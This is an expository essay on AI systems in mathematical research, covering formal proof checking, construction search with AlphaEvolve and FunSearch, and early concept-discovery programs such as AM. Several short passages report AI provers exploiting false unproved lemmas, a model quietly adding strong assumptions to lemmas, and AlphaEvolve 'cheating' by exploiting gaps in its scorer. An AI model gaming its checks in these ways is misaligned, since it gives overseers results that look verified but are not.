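A wrong intermediate lemma usually does little harm, because either its own proof or the next step fails. Readers of the Fermat formalisation therefore need not inspect its 29,500 theorems. They only need to know that the final statement is right, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib. In a formalised textbook, every theorem's statement needs checking, because somebody may want to use any of them.

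Machine checking does not protect against a false lemma that still has `sorry` in place of a proof. Tao found that AI provers often exploited statements from the literature that someone had formalised wrongly and left unproved. A false statement implies anything, so the provers could derive whatever they had been asked to prove. People usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when later, difficult results became easy. The provers were also good at finding simple counterexamples to badly formalised statements.

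Chen and colleagues limit human checking to the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few milestone lemmas, all fixed in advance. A second AI agent sees only the Lean code and translates it back into ordinary mathematics, so a person can compare the translation with the original statement without reading Lean. In one example, the agent pointed out that the Lean version covers the case n = 0.

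Buzzard checked a small result in under five minutes. In July an acquaintance sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck's. He declined to read it and asked for Lean code, which AI produced within four hours. He scanned the 1,076 lines for anything that could harm his computer, checked that the theorem was the right one and used only Mathlib's definitions, and compiled the file.

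Checking a formal proof should include reviewing the list of axioms it uses. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in which Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for the same operation on text. The security company used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was sound, but the proof used a command that trusts compiled code. Lean's axiom report listed this as an extra assumption beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

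### Long proofs and their upkeep

In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in February what would go wrong with a library that AI wrote and maintained without Mathlib's standards. He expected proofs ten times too long, pointless definitions and lemmas, and hard-to-maintain code. Joseph Myers suspected that the factor of ten would apply at every level of a development, because poorly organised code duplicates its lemmas and then duplicates the duplicates. A development three levels deep could then be 1,000 times too long. Others worried about how much computation it would take to compile the library, and Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much using definitions it had designed itself.

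The Fermat proof largely answered Dedecker. It has many layers of AI-written theory, and Buzzard concluded that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". It also draws on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from two human-led projects. The warning about resource use was sound, since the code is more than five times the size of Mathlib and Buzzard found that it takes nearly twenty times as long to compile.

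Tao's June post described the same trade-off on a smaller scale. AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, often at the wrong level of generality, and reading and organising them had become the bottleneck. The essay on his post also describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code had formalised. Where the proof should have shown that A equals B, Claude Code showed only that B is zero whenever A is, which was enough for the theorem but useless elsewhere.

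Meek and colleagues tried to measure reuse and found that when a textbook result depended on an earlier one, the Lean code referenced the earlier one less than half the time. But in 24 of the 30 omissions they inspected, the proof used a Mathlib lemma instead, which is good practice.

How good a formal proof needs to be depends on its purpose. Tao distinguishes four levels: "canonical" work such as Mathlib, "publication" level, "prototype" level and the "bare proof", which establishes that a theorem is true and little else. He places his own number theory project at prototype level because its constants keep changing. His students are building AI tools that adapt existing arguments when someone improves a constant, so that the literature could become a "living spreadsheet". The tools need several hours per search and work well when the change is small.

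### Who designs the definitions

Definitions need more care than lemmas, because a wrong one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. In the February discussion, Shreyas Srinivas described prompting an OpenAI model to formalise a famous theorem about networks of computers. The model handled the opening definitions well, but when the proofs became difficult, it added very strong assumptions to its lemmas. After Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard thought checking the important definitions would take people little time, but Chris Henson, who works mostly on computer science, found it time-consuming.

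A definition can also be correct and still be a poor choice. One textbook calls a matrix A power-bounded if some constant C bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean version by Meek and colleagues' agent includes the bound as an argument, so `PowerBounded M A` means that M bounds the size of all powers of A. This follows Mathlib's custom and lets later theorems refer to the bound, but the AI judge marked it as a mistake. Similarly, the Lean statement of Lemma D uses a bare relation `adj` instead of Mathlib's graph type, which makes the lemma easier to apply to subsets of the cube.

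Mathlib's value depends on thousands of such choices fitting together. *Accelerating mathematics*, another of Buzzard's posts, notes that the library still lacks hundreds of the definitions that modern mathematics uses. Without them, AI cannot state many current problems in Lean, let alone solve them. Writing these definitions is level 5 work on the five-level scale, though the concepts are usually already in the literature. The formaliser has to find a version of each that suits theorems nobody has formalised yet.

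People still decide which versions Mathlib adopts, and they are short of time. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposals for changes in September 2026, with more than 600 active in the review queue. The library does not accept AI reviews, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of it has been poor. None of the Fermat code can be added as it stands, but Mathlib has accepted some results from Tao's project, including Chebyshev's theorems on the number of primes. Buzzard is still committed to adding the basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

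## Searching for constructions and counterexamples

Formalisers mostly work with existing objects and concepts, but many proofs need something nobody has written down yet, such as a particular point, graph or set of numbers. Supplying such an object is level 3 on the five-level scale.

### Adding a point to a diagram

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, pairs a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has derived every fact it can from the diagram. If the goal is not among those facts, the model adds a point and the engine runs again.

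Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, illustrate this with an isosceles triangle. The sides AB and AC are equal, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. With A, B and C alone, the engine does not reach the goal. The model then proposes the midpoint of BC:

```
given   AB = AC
goal    ∠ABC = ∠ACB
add     D, the midpoint of BC

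1. BD = DC, and B, D, C lie on one line    D is the midpoint of BC
2. ∠ABD = ∠ACD                             triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides
3. ∠ABC = ∠ACB                             from 2, since D lies on BC
```

The problem does not mention D, and one could add infinitely many other points. Earlier programs chose points using hand-written rules, such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO by its own length".

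Few human geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They sampled nearly a billion random diagrams, ran the engine on each and traced every derived fact back to the points and steps it depended on. In one diagram, the proof that a line HA is perpendicular to BC used two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line. The training example therefore left D and E out of the problem and put them in the solution. The model learned from such examples to add points itself. The process produced 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of them with at least one added point.

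The test set was 30 geometry problems from past IMOs. The engine alone proved 14. It proved 15 with points suggested by the general-purpose model GPT-4, 18 with the hand-written rules and 25 with AlphaGeometry's model. The average human gold medallist solves a similar number to AlphaGeometry. When Trinh and colleagues cut the search to less than 2 per cent of its normal size, AlphaGeometry still proved 21, so its success depended more on choosing good points than on trying many.

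AlphaGeometry works in a narrow language that can express only about three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems and excludes inequalities. Lean was no better suited to these problems in 2024, because its library, Mathlib, still lacked basic notions such as the circle inscribed in a triangle. Hubert and colleagues therefore used AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry 2, at that year's IMO.

### Evolving programs that build objects

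A point that AlphaGeometry adds either leads to a proof or does not. Other problems give more feedback because some constructions are better than others, so a program can improve one gradually.

One such problem is to find the largest cap set in n dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four points, and nobody knows the exact maximum beyond six dimensions.

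*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a DeepMind system that searches for a program that builds a large cap set instead of searching for the set directly. People wrote most of the program, a skeleton that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that does not break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. In two dimensions, for example, the priority −(x + y) makes the skeleton keep (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and reject the other five points.

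The score is the size of the resulting set. The search then runs in a loop:

```
programs = [a simple starting program]
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parents = two programs, favouring high scores and short code
    child   = the language model's attempt to improve on the parents
    object  = the result of running the child, with limits on time and memory
    if the object obeys the rules of the problem:
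        add the child to programs, with score(object)
return the program with the highest score
```

FunSearch runs this loop on several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deletes the weaker half of the populations and replaces each deleted population with a new one, started from a good program in a surviving population, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. The language model had no special training for the task, and a search used about a million samples from it.

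FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the record had been 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so the method depends on many runs, which are practical because a program can check a cap set in moments.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code instead of one short function and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It usually evolves programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus produce a program that tests millions of candidates. In another mode, the program must handle every size of a problem, and its score is averaged over many sizes, which favours general rules over constructions that happen to work at one size.

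### The trial on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report that it rediscovered the best known constructions in most cases and improved on them in several. Some of the problems were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result.

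| Problem | Record before | AlphaEvolve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | beaten |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | beaten |
| Largest set of remainders modulo 205 with no two differing by a square | 12 | 12 | matched |
| Least energy of 306 electrons on a sphere | 43,862.5698 | 43,862.5698 | matched |
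| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 | missed |

A sequence of +1s and −1s has discrepancy 2 if the running total of every d-th term, for any d, stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve found one of length 200 without help, and one of length 380 after a person suggested trying multiplicative functions.

Hints from people also made a large difference on other problems. On one problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the researchers gave it code for a classical family of sets. On another, it found much smaller sets once they told it that a certain size was possible, without saying how to reach it. Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results from the system than other users.

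Some of the new records were later beaten. AlphaEvolve raised a bound comparing sums and differences of whole numbers from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and people then raised it to 1.173 with methods that were more mathematical. AlphaEvolve's main advantage was that it could be applied to many problems, each of which took a few hours at most to set up. On one standard test, it beat the published bound for a few dollars using a cheap language model.

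### From nine graphs to a theorem

In April 2026, a result from Carnegie Mellon University went beyond individual objects to a proof that covers infinitely many. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined. Here, a graph is called good for two numbers s and t if it contains neither s points that are all joined to one another nor t points with no joins among them. Ramsey's theorem implies that there are only finitely many good graphs for each s and t. A good graph is doubly saturated if adding or removing any single join makes it no longer good.

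Five points in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours, form a doubly saturated graph for s = t = 3. Joining any two unjoined points completes a triangle, and removing any join leaves its two ends and the point opposite with no joins among them. In 1982 Grinstead and Roberts found three more doubly saturated graphs and asked whether there were any others.

For s = 4 and t = 4, the researchers could check a complete list. For t = 5, they used a SAT solver, which showed that no such graph has 18 points or fewer but did not finish the 19-point case within a day. Several of the graphs for t = 4 had the symmetry of a ring, so they restricted the search to graphs in which the number of steps between two points around the ring determines whether they are joined. The solver then found an example with 19 points.

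Larger cases needed too many clauses for the solver, so ChatGPT-5.1 Pro wrote special search code and found a ring graph for every t from 6 to 12, bringing the total to nine examples. The researchers then asked it for a general rule. It identified that every example had 6t − 11 points and, after several attempts, found a rule for the joins that fitted all nine. The researchers contributed mainly by steering it towards approaches they thought promising. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro could not prove that the rule always worked, but a later model, ChatGPT-5.4 Pro, proved it and simplified the rule. Under the simplified rule, with m = t − 2, two points are joined if they are m steps apart, or anywhere from 2m + 1 to 3m steps apart.

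For t = 4 this gives a ring of 13 points, with joins at 2, 5 and 6 steps. No four of its points are all joined to one another. If four were, the gaps between them around the ring would add up to 13, and each gap would be either 2 or at least 5. Two gaps of 5 or more would bring the total to at least 14, so at least three of the gaps would be 2. Two of those would be next to each other, putting their outer ends 4 steps apart, and points 4 steps apart are not joined. The same argument works for every larger t.

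Gemini 3 Deep Think then wrote out the proof in detail, and Aristotle formalized it in over 1,000 lines of Lean on its second attempt. The theorem answers the 1982 question by giving infinitely many doubly saturated graphs. The problem had been dormant since then, so the 44-year wait is little indication of how hard it was. A similar rule for s = 3 passed every check up to t = 63 but was still unproved in April.

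### Where the method breaks

These searches need a score that a computer can calculate quickly and exactly, and preferably one that rises in small steps. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. The choice of score can decide whether a search succeeds. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it also gives credit for near misses.

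A construction also proves a bound in only one direction. The 593 spheres show that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, while the best upper bound is 868. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, including Sendov's on the roots of polynomials, but this is only weak evidence that they are true.

*SqueezeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on machine-checked bounds, shows that checking a construction can be much easier than checking a proof that nothing better exists. A Golomb ruler has marks at whole numbers with no two pairs the same distance apart, such as 0, 1, 4 and 6. The agents could import the best known rulers with up to 100 marks, because a computer can check a ruler by comparing distances. But the proof that no 28-mark ruler is shorter than 585 relies on an exhaustive search too large for the benchmark's computing budget. Heule,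 who worked on the Ramsey graphs, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *From Proof to Program* that automated reasoning has settled old problems "occasionally with gigantic proofs".

A search will also exploit any gap between the score and the problem. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the scorer tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is 0 at all those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this "cheating phenomenon" on the first problem they tried. AlphaEvolve kept proposing very irregular functions that earned impossibly high scores because the scorer's numerical integration was inaccurate for them.

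Researchers guarded against numerical errors in several ways. For some problems they allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, and they sometimes used exact arithmetic, which is slower. For the problem of touching spheres, they accepted a tiny numerical error only because a theorem guarantees that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

Exact scores can also mislead. In one problem, the goal is to find a set of N numbers, modulo a prime, with few different sums and products. Simple constructions give about N^1.5 of one or the other, and AlphaEvolve did slightly better for primes near a billion. After analysing its program, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear as the primes grew.

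A construction may be correct without offering any insight into why it works. AlphaEvolve's best function for one inequality has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot. Its arrangements of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon set records but lacked a symmetry that Johann Schellhorn then used to refine them.

### From an object to a principle

A construction can reasonably count as a new idea if people can use what is in it on other problems. This is sometimes possible with a short program but rarely with a list of numbers. FunSearch's largest collection for the cap set problem has 237,984 vectors, and a program of a few lines generates it.

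That collection came from a principle that people had noticed in an earlier program. FunSearch had found a set of 12-coordinate vectors that serves as a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers saw that the code treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They checked that the set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group, and then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. Such sets are rare, but the restriction shrank the search enough to handle 24 coordinates. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ. The original program had raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetry raised it to 2.2202. The upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

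Tao wrote two papers based on AlphaEvolve's constructions. The first concerns Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a grid modulo a prime. Every point of the grid must have a line through it that lies in the set, except perhaps for the point itself. AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. People replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, producing a set that improved on both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

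The second paper concerns the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which compares the uncertainty in different weighted sums of two random numbers. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to solve hundreds of versions at once, and the best distributions it found resembled bell curves on a grid. Tao used that shape to prove a bound for a family of versions, then guessed the matching bound in the other direction and proved it with existing methods.

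In another case, the researchers believed they knew exactly which constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its examples indicated that more constants might work. The researchers had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang then proved by a new method.

Other surprising constructions were close to familiar ones. In a four-dimensional grid, AlphaEvolve found a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. Most of the set matched a published construction, although the researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper describing it. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system excels where standard ideas suffice but nobody has had time to find the right combination, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.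 The principles that people drew from its constructions reach level 4 on the five-level scale.

Sometimes the AI extracts the principle itself, as in the Ramsey work, where a language model turned nine examples into a general rule. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a formula that splits a network of one-way links into closed tours, each visiting every point once. An OpenAI model found the unit distance counterexample in May 2026, and a week later people used a technique from it to disprove another conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. People had posed the question in all three cases, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers were looking for graphs with a property that mathematicians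 had already defined by 1982.

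## Programs that propose definitions and conjectures

Since the 1970s, a smaller line of research has built programs that also make their own conjectures and define their own concepts. Defining concepts is level 5 on the five-level scale. As with new variables for a SAT solver, it is easy to produce candidates but hard to choose which to keep.

### AM and the route to prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes the first famous attempt at a program that proposes definitions and conjectures. The program, also called AM, started with 115 concepts about sets and lists, such as union, equality and the composition of two operations. It had no concept of number and could not prove anything.

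AM kept a record for each concept, with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, conjectures and so on. Most of the slots were empty at first. AM's only activity was to pick a slot and fill it or check it, using about 250 rules of thumb that Lenat had written. A rule could fill a slot, create a concept or propose further tasks, and it had to attach a rated reason to every task it proposed. AM then worked on the task with the highest priority:

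```
priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2·A + 0.3·F + 0.5·C)
```

The R's are the ratings of the reasons for the task. A, F and C are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, on a scale up to 1,000. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, and its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root comes to 648, so the first factor is 0.648. Checking is worth 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the second factor is 630. The priority is therefore 408, which also gave the task about 41 seconds of computing time.

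Lenat wrote the formula as a first guess and found that its exact form mattered little. In one experiment, AM alternated between its top task and a random one and took twice as long, as expected if the random tasks achieved almost nothing.

The path from sets to prime numbers shows how the rules worked together. One rule proposes loosening any test that objects rarely pass. Random lists are hardly ever equal, so AM looked for a weaker test than equality and arrived at "has the same length as", a rudimentary form of number. It had defined the natural numbers by its 44th task and multiplication by its 57th. A rule about reversing interesting operations then led from multiplication to the divisors of a number. Finally, a rule about extreme cases directed AM to numbers with very few divisors:

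```
no divisors       none found
one divisor       only the number 1
two divisors      24 examples, such as 13
three divisors    11 examples, such as 49, all of them squares
```

On the next task, AM found that the square roots of the numbers with three divisors all had two divisors, and that squaring a number with two divisors always gave one with three. It calculated that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The person watching the run then told AM to call these numbers primes.

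AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and printed a warning that this one would be "cute but useless". The warning came from one of Lenat's rules. Because AM had derived primes from divisors, the rule favoured conjectures that linked primes to multiplication or division over those that linked them to addition.

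AM was unreliable at judging which concepts to pursue. It defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, found no pattern and dropped them. When a person told it to continue, it found that the odd ones are exactly the odd primes plus 2. This is easy to prove, since two primes with an odd sum must include 2, the only even prime.

A run of AM ended with about 300 concepts. The program never mastered remainders or exponents, which limited its number theory. Lenat acknowledged that AM had found no mathematics on its own that was new to mankind. The best candidate for a new discovery was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. These numbers were new to Lenat, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

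### The dispute over how AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also titled *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence. They argued that researchers built impressive programs without making clear what ideas the programs contained, which left others nothing stable to build on. They wrote that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

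Lenat replied that he agreed with the general complaint but wished his critics had chosen somebody else's program. He conceded some sloppiness: the thesis lists 242 rules, but the code often merged several into one large block, and counting each block as one rule gave AM about 150. He also agreed that the passages his critics found obscure were central to how AM worked. Much of its power came from writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its definitions.

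The step from equality to length shows why this matters. A short program can compare two lists item by item, and deleting one of its conditions turns it into a test of length:

```
equal(x, y):   both are empty, or neither is empty
               and first(x) = first(y) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))

same(x, y):    both are empty, or neither is empty
               and same(rest(x), rest(y))
```

Lisp is a language for manipulating lists, so many basic ideas about sets and lists are short Lisp programs, and a small edit to one often produces another meaningful idea. This is less true of other subjects. Lenat expected that somebody would have to supply the concepts of continuity and infinity before AM could start on mathematical analysis.

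Later experiments suggest that much of AM's success came from its starting vocabulary. In a Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich cited a program by Wei-Min Shen that applied a few operators by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts. Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed up properly on the causes of its successes and failures.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blamed AM's limitations on its inability to discover powerful rules suited to each new field it reached. It had to explore numbers, for example, with rules written for sets. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, tried to discover rules as well as concepts. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote of the outcome that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

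### What mathematicians did with HR and Graffiti

Two later programs did get results into mathematical journals. Simon Colton developed HR in the late 1990s and named it after G. H. Hardy and Ramanujan. It builds concepts from old ones with a small set of general operations, such as counting, matching and negating. This is how it can reach one of its best-known concepts:

```
d divides n             starting concept
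τ(n)                    count: how many numbers d divide n
τ(n) divides n          match: the count is itself a divisor of n
```

Colton called a number refactorable if it is divisible by the number of its divisors, and published an article about such numbers in 1999. For example, 9 has three divisors, 1, 3 and 9, and 3 divides 9. The program HR scored concepts by hand-written measures of interestingness, and it could send its conjectures to an automatic prover and to a program that looks for counterexamples.

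Other mathematicians have since proved theorems about refactorable numbers, for instance that three consecutive whole numbers are never all refactorable. Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had already defined these numbers in 1990 and called them tau numbers, but HR produced its definition independently, and it was new to Colton.

Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz began in the 1980s, proposes conjectures but not concepts. It looks for inequalities between user-chosen numerical properties of graphs and discards any that fail for a graph in its collection. It also drops an inequality, even a true one, unless that inequality gives a sharper bound than all the existing ones for at least one stored graph. For example, if the existing upper bounds on a property come to 5 and 4 for a stored graph, Graffiti keeps a new bound that gives 3.

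One conjecture produced by the program Graffiti is that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is at most the largest number of points that can be chosen with no two joined. In a ring of five points, the average distance is 1.5 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

Graffiti's conjectures led to many published papers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026). Its descendant Graffiti³ also adds graphs to its collection to try to refute its own conjectures. Barkeshli and colleagues note that people supervised the work throughout, so a sceptic can still credit the discoveries to mathematicians using a tool. Graffiti's success is clearest in generating questions, since experts chose to spend time on them.

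### Keeping definitions that shorten the whole

The judgements of AM, HR and Graffiti rested on rules that somebody wrote by hand. Library learning replaces such rules with one general principle, which is to keep a definition if it pays for itself in length. The aim is to choose the library that minimises

```
size(library) + Σ size(proof given library)
```

where the sum runs over all the proofs in a collection. The same formula works for programs or statements. Take a collection with only one statement, that the sum of two even numbers is even, and count every variable, number and operator as one symbol. The parentheses, commas and definition signs are free.

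```
no definitions    (∃k, m = 2*k) → (∃k, n = 2*k) → (∃k, m + n = 2*k)

library A         IsEven n := ∃k, n = 2*k
                  IsEven m → IsEven n → IsEven (m + n)

library B         Double k := 2*k
                  (∃k, m = Double k) → (∃k, n = Double k) → (∃k, m + n = Double k)
```

| Library | Size of library | Size of statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| A, with `IsEven` | 9 | 10 | 19 |
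| B, with `Double` | 5 | 22 | 27 |

`IsEven` saves six symbols overall, so a program should keep it. `Double` adds two symbols overall, because each use saves only one. It would give a net saving from the sixth use. Barkeshli and colleagues quote the same calculation as a utility score from Stitch, a program that searches a collection for useful definitions. The score is the size of the collection before rewriting, minus the size of the definition, minus the size of the collection after rewriting. For `IsEven` this is 25 − 9 − 10 = 6.

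DreamCoder, a system from 2021, works in a loop. It solves small programming problems, looks for fragments that its solutions share, turns the best ones into new functions and invents practice problems from them. The new functions make solutions to harder problems shorter, so its search can find them.

Definitions can also build on earlier definitions. The time needed to find a definition grows roughly exponentially with its size, so several small steps are much faster to find than one large one. Building definitions on one another can shorten proofs enormously, as the theorems on proof length suggest. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines but would take about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in basic Lean terms.

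A compression score can undervalue a new concept because it measures only how much a definition shortens existing mathematics. If the collection contains only the statement that n is even, defining `IsEven` raises the total from 7 symbols to 11, so the program rejects the definition. Mathematicians often introduce a definition for theorems that nobody has proved yet, and the score does not count those future uses.

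### Learning a measure of interest

Another way to avoid hand-written rules is to let a program learn which conjectures are worth trying to prove. Minimo, which starts from elementary axioms and learns only from its own work, trains a conjecture generator and a prover together. The prover's search gives an estimate of how hard each statement was to prove, and the generator uses these estimates to learn to propose statements that the prover can only just prove. When a proof attempt fails, Minimo still counts the intermediate results it proved as successes and learns from them.

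A calculation can be hard but pointless, so difficulty is a poor substitute for interest. A 2025 system called Fermat (unrelated to the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem) tries instead to learn what is interesting. It can introduce a definition or conjecture, or search for a proof. Its operations include fixing a variable to a constant and composing two functions, much like those of AM and HR. It sends proofs to the SMT solver Z3.

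The program Fermat learns a scoring function that determines which of its concepts and conjectures to develop next. An evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's favours the functions that help it reach more of a given set of goals. In number theory and finite fields, the evolved functions beat hand-written ones.

The goals are theorems and concepts that people already consider important, so the test measures how well a scoring function leads back to known mathematics. This is a reasonable way to train such a function, but success in elementary number theory does not show whether it would pick out a good concept in a subject without a textbook.

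### Recovering homology from polyhedra

In March 2026, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, which tested whether a program could recover a more advanced concept, homology, from data about polyhedra. Homology uses linear algebra to count the holes in a shape. The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a similar challenge in 2024, but the group learned of it only after running its experiments.

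In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F is always 2 for a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, but a picture frame, which has a hole, gives 0. Henri Poincaré explained the difference in 1895.

In modern terms, two matrices describe a surface made of triangles. The matrix ∂₁ records which vertices each edge joins, and ∂₂ records which edges surround each triangle. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and its nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. The first Betti number, b₁, is the nullity of ∂₁ minus the rank of ∂₂. It counts the independent loops on the surface that do not enclose a patch of it. The smallest examples are a tetrahedron, which has the shape of a sphere, and a torus, the surface of a ring, made of 14 triangles:

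```
                               tetrahedron    torus
V, E, F                        4, 6, 4        7, 21, 14
V − E + F                      2              0
rank and nullity of ∂₁         3, 3           6, 15
rank and nullity of ∂₂         3, 1           13, 1
b₁ = nullity(∂₁) − rank(∂₂)    0              2
```

For each surface, the program received the sizes, ranks and nullities of the two matrices, but not V − E + F or the Betti numbers. The surfaces were spheres, tori and, in some runs, Klein bottles or disjoint unions of several surfaces, with 50 to 200 examples of each type. The program could combine the numbers using arithmetic, equality and logical connectives.

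Three parts interact. A conjecturing agent controls a search for formulas that fit the data. Several searches each look for an equation that holds on some of the surfaces, and a final one joins the equations into a logical statement. A skeptical agent decides how much each surface counts. The score of an equation is its weighted accuracy:

```
score(s) = Σ λᵢ·s(dᵢ) / Σ λᵢ
```

Here s(dᵢ) is 1 if the equation holds for surface dᵢ and 0 otherwise, and λᵢ is the weight the skeptical agent gives that surface. With 100 spheres and 100 tori at equal weight, V − E + F = 2 scores only 0.5. If the tori have weight 0, it scores 1, and the search can find it. Euler was in a similar position because he had not considered polyhedra with holes.

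The last part is a prover, which translates each statement into Lean and tries to prove it from a few facts of linear algebra. A proof ends the round and earns the conjecturing agent its largest reward, while the skeptical agent loses the same amount. Longer statements earn a small bonus, and a round stops after 50 steps even without a proof. No agent receives a reward for finding homology.

One of the statements that the system found and proved, for spheres and tori, is

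```
nullity(∂₁) + 1 = F   ⟹   V − E + F ≠ 0
```

Every surface in that run satisfies rank(∂₂) = F − 1, so the condition on the left amounts to b₁ = 0. The statement means that a surface without holes cannot have V − E + F = 0. It correctly links holes to V − E + F, but the textbook theorem is stronger and shows that V − E + F = 2 for such a surface.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed each part in turn to find out what it contributed. The table gives percentages for the data with only spheres and tori.

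| Version | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using b₁ | Proved statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full system | 2.5 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| No skeptical agent | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding proofs barely changed how often V − E + F appeared, but it raised the rate for b₁ by about three quarters. This fits the history, in which Euler found V − E + F by looking at examples and later mathematicians arrived at b₁ while working on proofs. The benefit of the skeptical agent is clearest among proved statements. For b₁ alone, the statistical ranges with and without the agent overlap.

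This was a rediscovery only in a qualified sense. Historically, the hardest step was describing a surface with matrices, and the researchers did that for the program. They also gave it the ranks and nullities, and b₁ is the difference of two of those numbers. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully control for this. The system produced false statements and trivial ones such as E = E. It did not single out b₁ as a quantity worth naming; people recognised b₁ in about one of every 18 statements.

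The researchers also gave the data on spheres and tori to language models, as a table with eight unlabelled columns, and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. All of these models were trained on text that covers homology. Across six prompts with mild hints, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. With a strong hint about invariants of shape, Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one.

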